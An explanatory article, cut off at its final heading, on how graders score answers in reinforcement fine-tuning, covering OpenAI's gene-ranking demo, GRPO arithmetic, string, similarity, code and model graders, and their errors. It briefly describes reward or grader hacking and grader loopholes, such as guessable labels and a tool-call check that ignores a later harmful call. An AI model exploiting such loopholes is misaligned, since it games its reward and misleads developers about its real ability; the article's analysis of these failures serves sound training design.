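# Grader models in reinforcement fine-tuning: how they score answers, why they confused people, and what happens when they err

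## What is a grader, and what does it do in the training loop?

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains an existing language model. The model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader can be anything that takes an answer and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. It can be a line of code that compares two pieces of text, a longer program, a second language model with written marking instructions, or a mixture of these. The terms "reinforcement fine-tuning" and "grader" reached a wide audience in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed an RFT service for its customers, although researchers elsewhere were already training models in much the same way.

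In an RFT run, the model learns what counts as a good answer only from the grader's score, not from example answers. If the grader marks a wrong answer right, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a correct one. Most practical questions about RFT are therefore questions about graders, and answering them requires knowing how training uses the score.

An RFT run can involve two language models, which are easy to mix up. One is the model being trained, which research papers call the policy. Its answers are scored, and its weights (the numbers inside it that determine what text it produces) change. The other is the grader model, which scores those answers, often by a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The grader model's weights normally don't change. The number a grader returns is called the reward. Papers also use the word "verifier" for a grader that decides whether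 an answer is correct. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, the verifier returns 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer, which is the known answer stored with the question, and 0 if it isn't.

A reward model also scores answers, but people first have to train it to do so, typically on rankings of answers from best to worst, as Glenn Lockwood's notes on *Reinforcement learning* describe. A grader model in OpenAI's sense, by contrast, is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt.

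### The gene demonstration

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI's preview broadcast of December 2024, the company's staff and Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, trained o1-mini to name the gene behind a patient's rare disease. O1-mini was a smaller and cheaper version of o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model (a model that writes out a line of thought before it answers). Reese's group and its partners had read hundreds of published case reports and extracted each patient's symptoms, the symptoms doctors had ruled out, and the mutated gene that caused the disease. About 1,100 of these cases made up the training set.

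Each example contained a case description, such as that of a 51-year-old woman with hyperthyroidism and other symptoms, and instructions to list the genes that might be responsible, with the most likely first, and explain the choice. It also contained the correct gene, which the grader received but the model being trained did not.

The grader found the correct gene in the model's list and turned its position into a reward, from 1 for first place gradually down towards 0 for lower positions. In the example on screen, the correct gene was FOXE3, as the slides in The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* show. The model had put it second, and the grader returned 0.7. As the presenters described it, the model's explanation did not affect the score.

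A grader can be this simple only if the answers come in a form that leaves little room for dispute. Free-text diagnoses are much harder to score, since one disease can have several names and a near miss may or may not deserve credit. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which two people scored language-model diagnoses for 80 published hospital cases and agreed on only 66% of the scores. When two scorers disagree about an answer, no grader can give it a score that both would accept. In *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers using the service, which the company is now winding down, OpenAI advises checking before any training whether qualified experts, working separately from the same information, arrive at the same answer.

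OpenAI then tested the result on about 200 cases. The validation cases shared no correct genes with the training cases, so the model could not score well by memorizing which symptoms go with which gene. O1-mini put the right gene first in 17% of the test cases before fine-tuning and 31% after, according to *Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025), an independent attempt to repeat the exercise with open tools. The full-size o1, without fine-tuning, did so in 25%. The fine-tuned model included the right gene anywhere in its list in up to 45% of cases.

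With only 200 cases, these percentages are roughly 34, 62 and 50 patients. The improvement over the untrained o1-mini is too large to attribute to chance. The lead over o1 is about a dozen patients, and chance could easily produce a gap that size if the two results are treated as independent samples. The headline claim that a small fine-tuned model beat the big one is therefore plausible but uncertain.

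The demonstration also didn't show that the model was good at the job in absolute terms. Reese said on the broadcast that he had no like-for-like comparison with existing software. The benchmark by Reese and colleagues gives some idea, though it tested only models that hadn't been fine-tuned on the task, and they had to name diseases, whereas the model in the demonstration had to name genes. On 5,213 case reports, the best language model, o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an established diagnostic program working from the same symptoms, did so in 35.5%. Reese and colleagues point out that naming the gene is arguably harder than naming the disease, so the demonstration's 31% can't be compared directly with Exomiser's figure.

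### Copying an answer and scoring one

The older and more common method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes or collects a complete answer to each question, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. The model learns to produce text like the examples. OpenAI's presenters recommended this method for changing a model's tone, style or response format, and those changes don't seem to need anything more elaborate.

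Copying works poorly for the gene task because the dataset contains the right gene for each patient but no written reasoning from the symptoms to the gene. Training the model to copy the bare gene name would teach it to name a gene without reasoning, and an expert would need a very long time to write 1,100 examples of the reasoning. RFT avoids this problem because recognizing a good answer takes much less work than writing one. The model produces its own reasoning, the grader checks the final answer, and training reinforces whatever led to a high score. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* that supervised fine-tuning matches completions, while reinforcement fine-tuning matches answers.

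A supervised run typically goes through its examples once or twice, because the text to copy is the same each time. An RFT run can return to the same question many times, because the model produces new answers for the grader to score. Lambert wrote of hundreds or thousands of passes over a few examples. Other runs need far fewer. In the recreation of the gene demonstration, most of the improvement came by the tenth pass.

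The presenters said RFT needs only "a few dozen examples", though the run they showed used 1,100. Even a small set of questions can produce many answers to grade. OpenAI's guide reproduces a log entry from a real job with a grader model. Dividing the token totals in that entry by the averages gives 501 answers in a single training step, averaging about 3,300 tokens of reasoning each. The step took twelve minutes and the job had 20 steps, so the grader model would have scored about 10,000 answers by the end, too many for a person to check during training.

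### One training step

OpenAI says its platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and applies "policy-gradient updates" based on the scores. It does not publish the details, so the explanation below uses the arithmetic of a published method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper in 2024. *PrAg-PO* (2026) names three widely used open training libraries, TRL, verl and slime, when describing how GRPO is implemented in practice. OpenAI's algorithm may differ, but any policy-gradient method has to do something similar.

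Suppose the model answers four times for one patient in the gene dataset. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. One answer puts the right gene first, one puts it second, and two leave it out. The grader returns rewards of 1, 0.7, 0 and 0.

The next step compares each answer with the others. Older methods used a second neural network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains, gets rid of that network and uses the group's own average. The result is the advantage, which measures how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average for the same question:

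*advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation*

The mean is 1.7 ÷ 4 = 0.425. The differences from it are 0.575, 0.275, −0.425 and −0.425, and the standard deviation, the typical size of those differences, is about 0.44. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.31, 0.63, −0.97 and −0.97.

For each answer, the training procedure then computes how to change the model's weights to make that answer's tokens more probable. It multiplies this direction of change by the answer's advantage, adds up the results over all the answers, and updates the weights by a small step. The answer with an advantage of 1.31 gets a strong push toward higher probability, the one with 0.63 gets a push about half as strong, and the two failures get a push toward lower probability. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions, and the same grader scores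 those answers to start the next cycle.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that in GRPO every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the best answer contained a shrewd inference from an absent symptom, a false statement about thyroid disease and some padding, all three become more likely. The method relies on repetition to separate the useful parts from the rest. Over thousands of answers, a useful inference should appear more often in the high-scoring ones, while padding should appear in good and bad answers alike, so that the increases and decreases in its likelihood roughly cancel. If padding happens to occur more often in high-scoring answers, they don't cancel, and the model learns to pad.

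Two mechanisms keep the training steps small. One, called clipping, limits how much a single batch can change the probability of any one token. With a limit of 20%, for instance, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote the answer, raising it above 0.12 brings no further benefit in training. The other is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy. Both slow the model's movement toward whatever the grader rewards, whether or not the grader is right.

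The grader's scale matters more than one might expect. The table below shows how three graders score the same four answers: the one from the demonstration, one that returns 1 divided by the gene's rank, and one that gives credit only for first place.

| Position of the right gene | Demonstration: reward | Advantage | 1 ÷ rank: reward | Advantage | First place only: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
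| First | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Not in the list | 0 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Not in the list | 0 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |

The answer in the second row has the right gene in second place. Training encourages this answer if the grader gives partial credit, but if only first place earns credit, training discourages it as much as the two answers that missed the gene entirely.

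*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* tested this difference on a related task, in which the model ranks a given list of candidate genes for a disease or trait. The author trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 600 examples, once with rewards of 1 ÷ rank and once with credit for first place only. The two versions put the right gene first about equally often, but the version trained with partial credit was significantly better, in the statistical sense, at getting it into the top five or lower cut-offs. This fits the table, because only the partial-credit grader rewarded ranking the right gene high when it wasn't first.

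In the same experiment, RFT raised accuracy for first place from 0.24 to 0.50, level with a Llama model about nine times the size. The starting figure was low partly because, in 36% of the examples, the untrained model reasoned for so long that it ran out of room before listing any genes. Instructing that model to keep its reasoning under 200 words, without training it, raised accuracy to 0.38. So perhaps half of the gain from RFT came from learning to finish in time. That is useful, but it is different from learning genetics, and the reward curve alone doesn't distinguish the two.

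### What follows from comparing answers with each other

Since the advantage is relative, the same reward can encourage an answer in one group and discourage it in another. If the other three answers above had all scored 1, the mean would have been 0.925 and the answer that scored 0.7 would have had an advantage of −1.73. This is reasonable, because the model has shown that it can do better on that patient. But a grader model might also give 1 to three good answers and 0.99 to a fourth for no particular reason. The fourth would get the same advantage of −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, and GRPO would treat a good answer as a clear failure.

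*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related side effect in which questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers produce larger advantages, because their scores have a small standard deviation. With eight answers and all-or-nothing scoring, a single correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer gets 1 if four are correct. Rare successes have a large effect on training, and so do rare mistakes by the grader. If it marks one wrong answer right and the other seven wrong, the answer marked right gets an advantage of 2.65.

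When all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy still applies, but it carries no information about the task.) This is true whether the four answers all score 0 or all score 1, so a question the model always gets right is as useless for training as one it always gets wrong. A grader that gives every answer 0.8 is equally useless. OpenAI tells developers to run the grader on the untrained model first, and not to use RFT if the scores sit at the minimum or maximum.

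RFT can't start improving a model that never succeeds, because it selects among answers the model already produces, and none of them earns a point. Very rare success is almost as bad. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a correct answer each time, and the grader gives no partial credit. With four answers per question, only about 4% of questions will yield a correct one. With 64 answers the figure is 47%, but generating them takes sixteen times the compute. This helps explain why people often run GRPO with many samples per question, and why partial credit is attractive for hard tasks. An answer that ranks the right gene eighth is poor, but it is better than one that omits the gene, and a grader that scores it higher gives training somewhere to begin. Partial credit doesn't help if the gene never appears in the list.

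Lucky guesses cause another problem. The grader in the gene demonstration scored only the final list, not the reasoning behind it. When bad reasoning leads to the right answer, training reinforces the bad reasoning. How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a model that fills in security questionnaires, where part of each answer is a label of yes, no or needs review. A model that picked the label at random would be right a third of the time. In a group of four such answers, there is a 79% chance that some would be right and some wrong, which would produce advantages from noise alone. The noise should average out over a long run, but until then it obscures the signal. OpenAI advises making tasks "guess-proof", for instance by splitting the categories more finely or turning multiple choice into open questions. The gene task is hard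 to guess because the human genome has about 20,000 genes, so a random guess is very unlikely to be FOXE3.

If the model guesses the right answer by luck and the grader marks it right, the grader has made no error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader marks right, and a false negative is a right answer that it marks wrong. A third kind of failure is grader hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. The update rule receives only the score, so it can't distinguish these cases. An answer with an advantage of 1.31 is reinforced just as strongly whether its reward came from good diagnosis, luck, or a bug in the code that reads the list.

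Little of this was new in December 2024. Ai2 had recently published Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models and training methods. It included what Ai2 called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, wrote in Interconnects that OpenAI's method was "extremely similar", with the same data format and the same type of optimizer. He inferred this from how OpenAI presented its service, since the company had released few technical details. He also pointed out that graders came from language model testing, where people had long used code, a second model, or both to mark thousands of answers automatically.

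OpenAI added the option for customers to supply their own grader. On the broadcast, John Allard, an OpenAI engineer, said that the customer provides the dataset and the grader, and OpenAI's training system handles the rest. Lambert thought this could be valuable for work such as code, where a good score might depend on whether the program runs, how fast it is and how well it is documented. But he wrote that specialists knew designing rewards to be a "rabbit hole", and that it remained to be seen whether OpenAI could explain it to everyone else.

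## How do rules and code turn an answer into a score?

To supply a grader to OpenAI's service, a customer writes a short configuration that states what kind of grader to use, which text to score and what to compare it with. OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for the format, describes three kinds that don't rely on a model's judgement: a string check that tests whether two texts match, a text-similarity score, and a Python program. These graders normally give the same answer the same score every time, and a person can trace any score back to a rule. They go wrong when the model being trained produces an answer that the person who wrote the rule didn't think of.

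The format won't last much longer at OpenAI, where even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. But Microsoft documents almost the same format for its own cloud service, and researchers who run their own training use the same kinds of check.

### How the grader gets its material

Each row of the training data contains the messages the model receives, plus any fields the developer adds for the grader. In OpenAI's security-questionnaire example, about a fictional company called Copernicus, the model returns a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. One sample row asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit (as it travels over a network). The right label is "needs review", because the company's policy mentions encryption only for stored data. The row stores that label in the `compliant`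 field and a reference explanation in the `explanation` field.

The grader's configuration refers to these fields through placeholders in double curly braces. `{{item.compliant}}` stands for a field of the dataset row, and `{{sample.output_json.compliant}}` stands for a field of the model's output. For each answer, the platform fills in the placeholders and runs the grader, so one configuration works for the whole dataset. `sample.output_text` holds the full answer as plain text. `sample.output_json` exists only if the developer has told the model to answer in a fixed structure.

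The grader receives only what the template includes. In the questionnaire example, the template for scoring explanations includes the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the question or the label the model chose. If the model answers "no" and then correctly explains why Copernicus does comply, it loses the marks for the label but none for contradicting itself.

### Matching text

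A string check compares two texts, the input and the reference, and returns 1 or 0. The `eq` operation returns 1 if they are identical, including capitalization, and `ne` returns 1 if they differ. The `like` operation returns 1 if the input contains the reference, and `ilike` does the same but ignores capitalization.

Exact matching suits labels, but it rejects correct answers over trivial differences such as capitalization. If the reference is "needs review" and the model writes "Needs review", the score is 0. The fixed structure in the questionnaire example doesn't prevent this, because it requires the label to be text but allows any text. Listing the three permitted labels in the structure would solve the problem.

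Partial matching, by contrast, can accept wrong answers. In the gene task, "It cannot be FOXE3" would score 1 because it contains "FOXE3", and so would a list of every human gene. The grader in OpenAI's demonstration avoided the problem with lists by scoring the gene's position in the list. Short reference answers are especially risky. If the right label is "no" and the grader uses `ilike`, the answer "unknown" scores 1 because it contains "no".

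### Measuring how alike two texts are

A text-similarity grader also takes two texts, but it returns a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's `fuzzy_match` compares them roughly character by character. In one of its code samples, "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" and "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair" score about 0.76. Other measures come from research on machine translation and summarization. BLEU counts how many of the answer's short runs of words also occur in the reference and marks down answers that are too short. ROUGE is a family of similar word-overlap measures.

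All of these compare wording, so an answer that contradicts the reference can score higher than one that paraphrases it. One standard form of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference is "The company encrypts customer data in storage", the answer "The company never encrypts customer data in storage" shares seven words with it and scores 0.93 (14/15). "We scramble the files that clients store with us" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only "the" and scores about 0.13 (2/16). OpenAI offers a measure that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but only for testing models, not for training them.

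Despite examples like these, similarity has worked better as a reward than one might expect. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports on training models to follow general instructions with BLEU as the whole reward. The results were competitive with those from a trained reward model on four benchmarks, and human evaluators rated the outputs about equally good. The method needs good reference answers. It probably also helps that training compares answers to the same question with each other, so a low BLEU score for a good answer does no harm if worse answers usually score even lower.

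Bug fixes are harder to score because two programmers rarely fix a bug with identical text, so exact matching would be useless. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported bugs by rewarding patches (sets of changes to the code) that resembled the developer's actual fix. A standard Python function scored the similarity from 0 to 1, and any answer in the wrong format got −1. Running the code would have been a better check, but that takes a lot of computing, and many projects come without a ready environment to run them in.

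With the same function, such a grader can give wrong code a high score. If the developer's fix is `if age >= 18:` and the model writes `if age > 18:`, the two lines have a similarity of 0.96, but the model's version excludes everyone who is exactly 18.

The trained model still clearly outperformed the original Llama model and solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Part of that score came from generating 500 patches per problem and using tests to help choose which one to submit. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), however, a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests one reason such rewards can fall short. When a patch's textual similarity to the reference fell below 0.5, the score became an unreliable guide for training, whereas a similarity score from a language model stayed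 useful. A patch that looks very different from the reference may be nonsense or another valid fix, and counting shared characters can't tell which.

The choice of measure also affects what the model learns. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares BLEU, METEOR and several versions of ROUGE as rewards for training a model to answer questions about recorded speech. Training on a measure gave the best results on that measure, but usually weaker results on the others. A rising similarity score is therefore weak evidence of better answers unless another measure also improves.

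### Checking an answer with a program

A Python grader is a function that receives the dataset row and the model's output and returns a number. It can run any calculation that fits the platform's limits, which on OpenAI's service are two minutes, 2 GB of memory and no network access.

A puzzle in Microsoft's guide shows why a program can be worth writing. The model must replace the question marks in 1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100 with arithmetic signs. The stored solution adds the numbers from 1 to 7 and then adds 8 × 9. But 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9 also makes 100, and a string check against the stored solution would reject it. A program can calculate the left-hand side and accept either solution. It must also check that the digits from 1 to 9 appear in order, or the answer "50 + 50 = 100" will pass.

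Mathematics graders usually have a reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes how they extract the final answer from the model's text, normalize it (for instance, by removing stray spaces) and compare it with the reference. They may compare the two as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as formulas, using algebra software to test whether they are equal.

Correct answers can fail at any of these stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability question with the reference answer 448/15625. An exact-match checker rejected the model's answer, 0.028672, although the two are equal, while a numerical comparison accepted it. Converting to numbers doesn't help in every case. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a rule-based checker rejecting 45° where the reference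 was π/4, although both describe the same angle. Such checkers also struggle to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", according to the same paper. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the reference as the main reason correct answers are rejected.

Some failures come from an answer's formatting rather than its mathematics. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was the checker's mistake. A widely used checker from the AI company Hugging Face, in its default setting, accepted the fraction ½ written in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, but rejected it with a full stop at the end. The test doesn't show how often such errors occur in training, because real models don't add stray full stops as often as Xin did.

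Numerical tolerance can let wrong answers through. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts a number if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000:

*|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|*

For a reference of 1,000, the permitted error is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted error is 1, so 10,001 passes. This rule works for measurements but not for counting problems, where an answer that is off by one is wrong. A separate rule for whole numbers would fix this problem.

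Graders usually score programming tasks with unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The score can be the fraction of tests passed, or 1 if the code passes them all and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that always returns the last number passes both tests, but it would fail on [5, 2]. Real test suites also let incorrect code pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that success rates on HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, fell after researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Tests can also reject correct code, for instance by requiring an error message that the task never specified.

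Even a mathematical proof checker has this kind of gap. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given but not, as Gupta and Joshi note, that the statement expresses the intended problem. If someone mistranslates the problem into Lean's language, a valid proof of the wrong statement gets full marks.

### What happens when a grader breaks

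If a Python grader raises an exception (an error that stops the program) or returns something other than a valid number, OpenAI's platform gives the answer a score of 0, so training treats it the same as a wrong answer.

A grader that rejects correct answers because of their formatting can teach the model odd habits. Suppose a grader uses Python's `float` function to convert the model's answer to a number. The function accepts "1234" but raises an exception on "1,234" because of the comma. If the model gives four correct answers to a question and two contain the comma, those two score 0 and the others score 1. The model learns to leave out commas, which may be harmless, but the training log shows a 50% success rate on a question the model always gets right. If all four answers contain the comma, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

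OpenAI therefore reports errors separately from rewards. These errors include answers without the required structure, placeholders that refer to a missing field, and exceptions in the grader's own code. OpenAI says a few badly structured answers are normal early in training, but a large number suggests a mistake in the configuration. If the grader's code raises enough exceptions, the whole job fails. Before training, a developer can test a grader on a single answer with an OpenAI tool that returns error flags alongside the reward. The flags help the developer tell a 0 caused by a faulty grader from one that may be a fair mark.

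### Combining several graders

Many tasks have parts that need to be graded differently. A multigrader runs several graders and combines their scores with a formula. In one example from OpenAI, the model extracts a name and an email address. A fuzzy match scores the name, because a misspelling is tolerable there, and an exact match scores the address, which has to be correct. The total is the average of the two scores, so an answer with the wrong address can't score above 0.5.

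The security questionnaire uses the same approach. A string check gives the label 1 or 0, a grader model gives the explanation a score between 0 and 1, and the formula is:

*total = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation*

The grader model's instructions include several explanations with the scores they should get, four of which concern encryption in transit. One, which earns 1, says that Copernicus encrypts stored data but that someone needs to check whether it encrypts data in transit. "Data is not encrypted in transit" earns 0, because nothing in the policy supports it. "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" earns 0.5, because the policy supports only the part about stored data. "All data is protected with encryption" earns 0.25, because it is vague. The table below pairs the explanations worth 1, 0 and 0.5 with labels and adds two other possible formulas for comparison.

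| Answer | Label score | Explanation score | OpenAI's formula | 0.2 × label + 0.8 × explanation | Label × explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, full explanation | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right label, worthless explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong label, half-right explanation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under OpenAI's formula, a correct label adds as much to the score as improving the explanation from worthless to perfect. The second answer scores higher than the third, even though its explanation is worse. If the label's weight fell below one third, the third answer would score higher.

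This matters most early in training, when full answers are rare. Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about encryption in transit, one like the second row and three like the third. Under GRPO, the answer like the second row gets an advantage of 1.73, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the unsupported claim that Copernicus doesn't encrypt data in transit.

The label is also easy to guess. Picking one of the three at random adds about 0.17 to a model's average total, and always giving the most common label can add more. Four of the six sample rows in OpenAI's guide have the label "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would gain an average of 0.33 across the six without knowing anything about Copernicus. The sample rows make guessing especially likely because they contain only the questions, and the security policy appears only in the grader model's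 instructions. OpenAI describes the rows as illustrative, and a real dataset would presumably also show the policy to the model being trained.

If the two scores were multiplied, a lucky label would earn nothing without a good explanation. But luck would matter more for a model that explains well and labels at random, because a perfect explanation would earn 0 or 1 depending on the guess, instead of the 0.5 or 1 it earns under OpenAI's formula. The third answer in the table, which is half right, would also get no credit, so a model early in training would have less to learn from.

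The weights alone don't determine how much each part of the score influences training. Once the model labels a question correctly every time, each answer to it gets the same 0.5 for the label. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes that constant, and then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the 0.5 weight on the explanation score. The explanation score alone then determines which answers training encourages, and it would do so just as strongly with a weight of 0.1. If the grader model scores explanations badly, the label score no longer offsets the effect on that question's training. OpenAI publishes the average score from each part of a multigrader as well as the total, so a developer can see when this happens.

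### Scoring tool calls

Sometimes the output to score is a tool call, an instruction to other software that names a function and gives the arguments to pass to it. OpenAI suggests scoring tool calls with two string checks, one for the name and one for the arguments, each worth half of the total score. In its example, the function is `get_acceptors` and the argument is a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures.

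Strict comparison works poorly for arguments. OpenAI warns that it rejects `1` when the reference has `1.0`, and a state's abbreviation when the reference spells out the name. It would also reject an answer with an extra space between two arguments. In chemistry, it can reject a correct answer because one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, such as `CCO` and `OCC` for ethanol.

OpenAI recommends a similarity score or a grader model instead. Similarity is risky for numbers, because 100 and 1000 look alike as text, but ordering 1000 units when the customer wanted 100 is a serious mistake. A short Python grader is often better. It can read the arguments as data, so that `1` equals `1.0` and spacing doesn't matter. It can also use RDKit, a chemistry package available on OpenAI's platform, to convert both SMILES strings to a standard form before comparing them.

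The example has two other weaknesses. The function's name is hardcoded in the grader instead of read from the dataset row, so the same function is correct for every row, and the model can get half the reward by calling it regardless of the question. The grader also checks only the first tool call in an answer, so a model that makes the right call and then a harmful one still gets full marks.

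## How does a grader model judge an answer?

Some answers are too varied for a rule or a program to score. A string check cannot determine whether an explanation of a security policy is accurate, and few programs can check whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same disease. For such tasks, a developer can have a second language model, the grader model, read each answer and return a numerical score. The score's reliability depends on how capable the grader model is and how much of the right answer the developer gives it.

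### One call to OpenAI's grader

In OpenAI's format, this kind of grader has the type `score_model`. The configuration names the grader model, the messages to send it and the range of permitted scores. OpenAI gives an example that uses o4-mini and a range from 0 to 1. The first message contains instructions to output 1 if the reference and the model's answer match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. The second message is a template: "Reference: {{item.reference_answer}}. Model answer: {{sample.output_text}}".

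The platform fills in the placeholders for each answer and sends the messages to the grader model. In OpenAI's test case, the reference is 1.0 and the answer is 0.9, so the second message becomes "Reference: 1.0. Model answer: 0.9". The grader model must reply in a fixed structure, with the score in a `result` field and a list of reasoning steps in a `steps` field. Each step has a description and a conclusion. A reply might have a result of 0.5 and a single step, which describes a comparison of the two numbers and has the conclusion that they are close but not equal.

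A result of 0 would be just as defensible, because it isn't clear how "somewhat similar in meaning" applies to numbers. The template also leaves out the question, so the grader model has no basis for judging whether 0.9 is a rounding error or a serious mistake. OpenAI calls this a dummy grader, and a real prompt would need to settle both points.

Only the result becomes the reward. The steps let the grader model reason about the score, and OpenAI suggests referring to the fields by name in the instructions, for instance to ask that a step's conclusion discuss a molecule's chemical bonds. The order of the fields may matter. If the grader model writes them in the order OpenAI lists them, the result comes first, and the steps can only justify a score it has already written. This should make little difference to a reasoning model such as o4-mini, which reasons before it replies, but it could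 affect GPT-4.1, which doesn't.

The platform then clips the result to the permitted range. If the range is 0 to 1, for example, 1.4 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0. If the grader's reply contains something other than a number where the score should be, the answer gets 0.

These rules stop a strange reply from producing an enormous reward, but they can also hide a mistake in the prompt. Suppose a developer asks for scores from 1 to 10 but sets the range from 0 to 1. Every valid score is at or above the top of the range, so every answer gets a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing. A range from 0 to 1 can also erase penalties. OpenAI mentions that a prompt can ask for −1.0 when an answer fails some condition, but this range turns that score into an ordinary 0. A range from −1 to 1 preserves the penalty, but then an answer whose grading failed gets 0, which is higher than the score of an answer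 that the grader model correctly penalized.

A grader model can also give the same answer different scores on different calls, because it picks tokens partly at random. Developers can set a seed to make these choices more repeatable or lower the temperature to make them less random, although OpenAI doesn't support temperature changes for reasoning models. Even small random differences can matter, because GRPO can turn a gap of 0.01 between equally good answers into a large advantage.

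### With a reference, with a rubric, or with neither

People use "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for three tasks that require different knowledge. The grader model may compare an answer with a reference, score it against a rubric, or judge it without either.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and the grader model is given the correct answer, 400, as a reference. If the model being trained answers "two fifths of them, so 400", the grader model only has to check that the numbers match. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

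Without the reference, the grader model has to solve the problem itself or find a flaw in the solution. A common mistake is to subtract the 500 even numbers and the 200 multiples of 5 from 1,000 and answer 300, which subtracts the 100 multiples of 10 twice. A grader model that makes the same mistake will mark 300 right and 400 wrong, and the model being trained will learn to make it too.

A grader that has a reference answer can be weaker than the model being trained, because whoever wrote the reference has already solved the problem. It still needs enough knowledge to recognize the same answer in different words. For example, hepatolenticular degeneration is another name for Wilson disease, and a grader that doesn't know this will reject a correct diagnosis that uses the other name. A grader instructed only to compare answers with the reference also can't correct an error in the reference.

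References help less when a question has many good answers. If an essay makes a sound argument that the reference essay doesn't contain, the grader model can't judge that argument by comparison alone. It has to rely on its own knowledge, much as it would without a reference.

There is some evidence that graders without references catch a smaller share of wrong answers as the model they are grading improves. Gupta and Joshi report that for one such verifier, this share fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. This is probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are the convincing ones, or occur on problems that the verifier can't solve either. The verifier also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

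This is a serious problem for training, where the model producing the answers is supposed to get stronger. A grader model that works well at the start of a run may be too weak by the end. It is unclear how quickly that happens, because nearly all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey were measured on fixed sets of answers, not on the changing output of a model in training.

A weaker grader can sometimes grade an answer without a reference because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In Microsoft's puzzle with the digits from 1 to 9, finding the right arithmetic signs requires a search, but one calculation is enough to check them. A short program can do that calculation more reliably than a language model, so such cases rarely need a grader model. Grader models are more useful for detecting faults such as an explanation that contradicts itself, which a careful reader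 can notice without being able to write a better explanation.

One prompt can give the grader model several kinds of help. OpenAI's prompt for the security questionnaire includes both a reference explanation and the company's policy. If an answer makes a claim that the explanation doesn't mention, the grader model can check it against the policy instead of relying on what it learned about encryption in training.

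### Turning a rubric into a score

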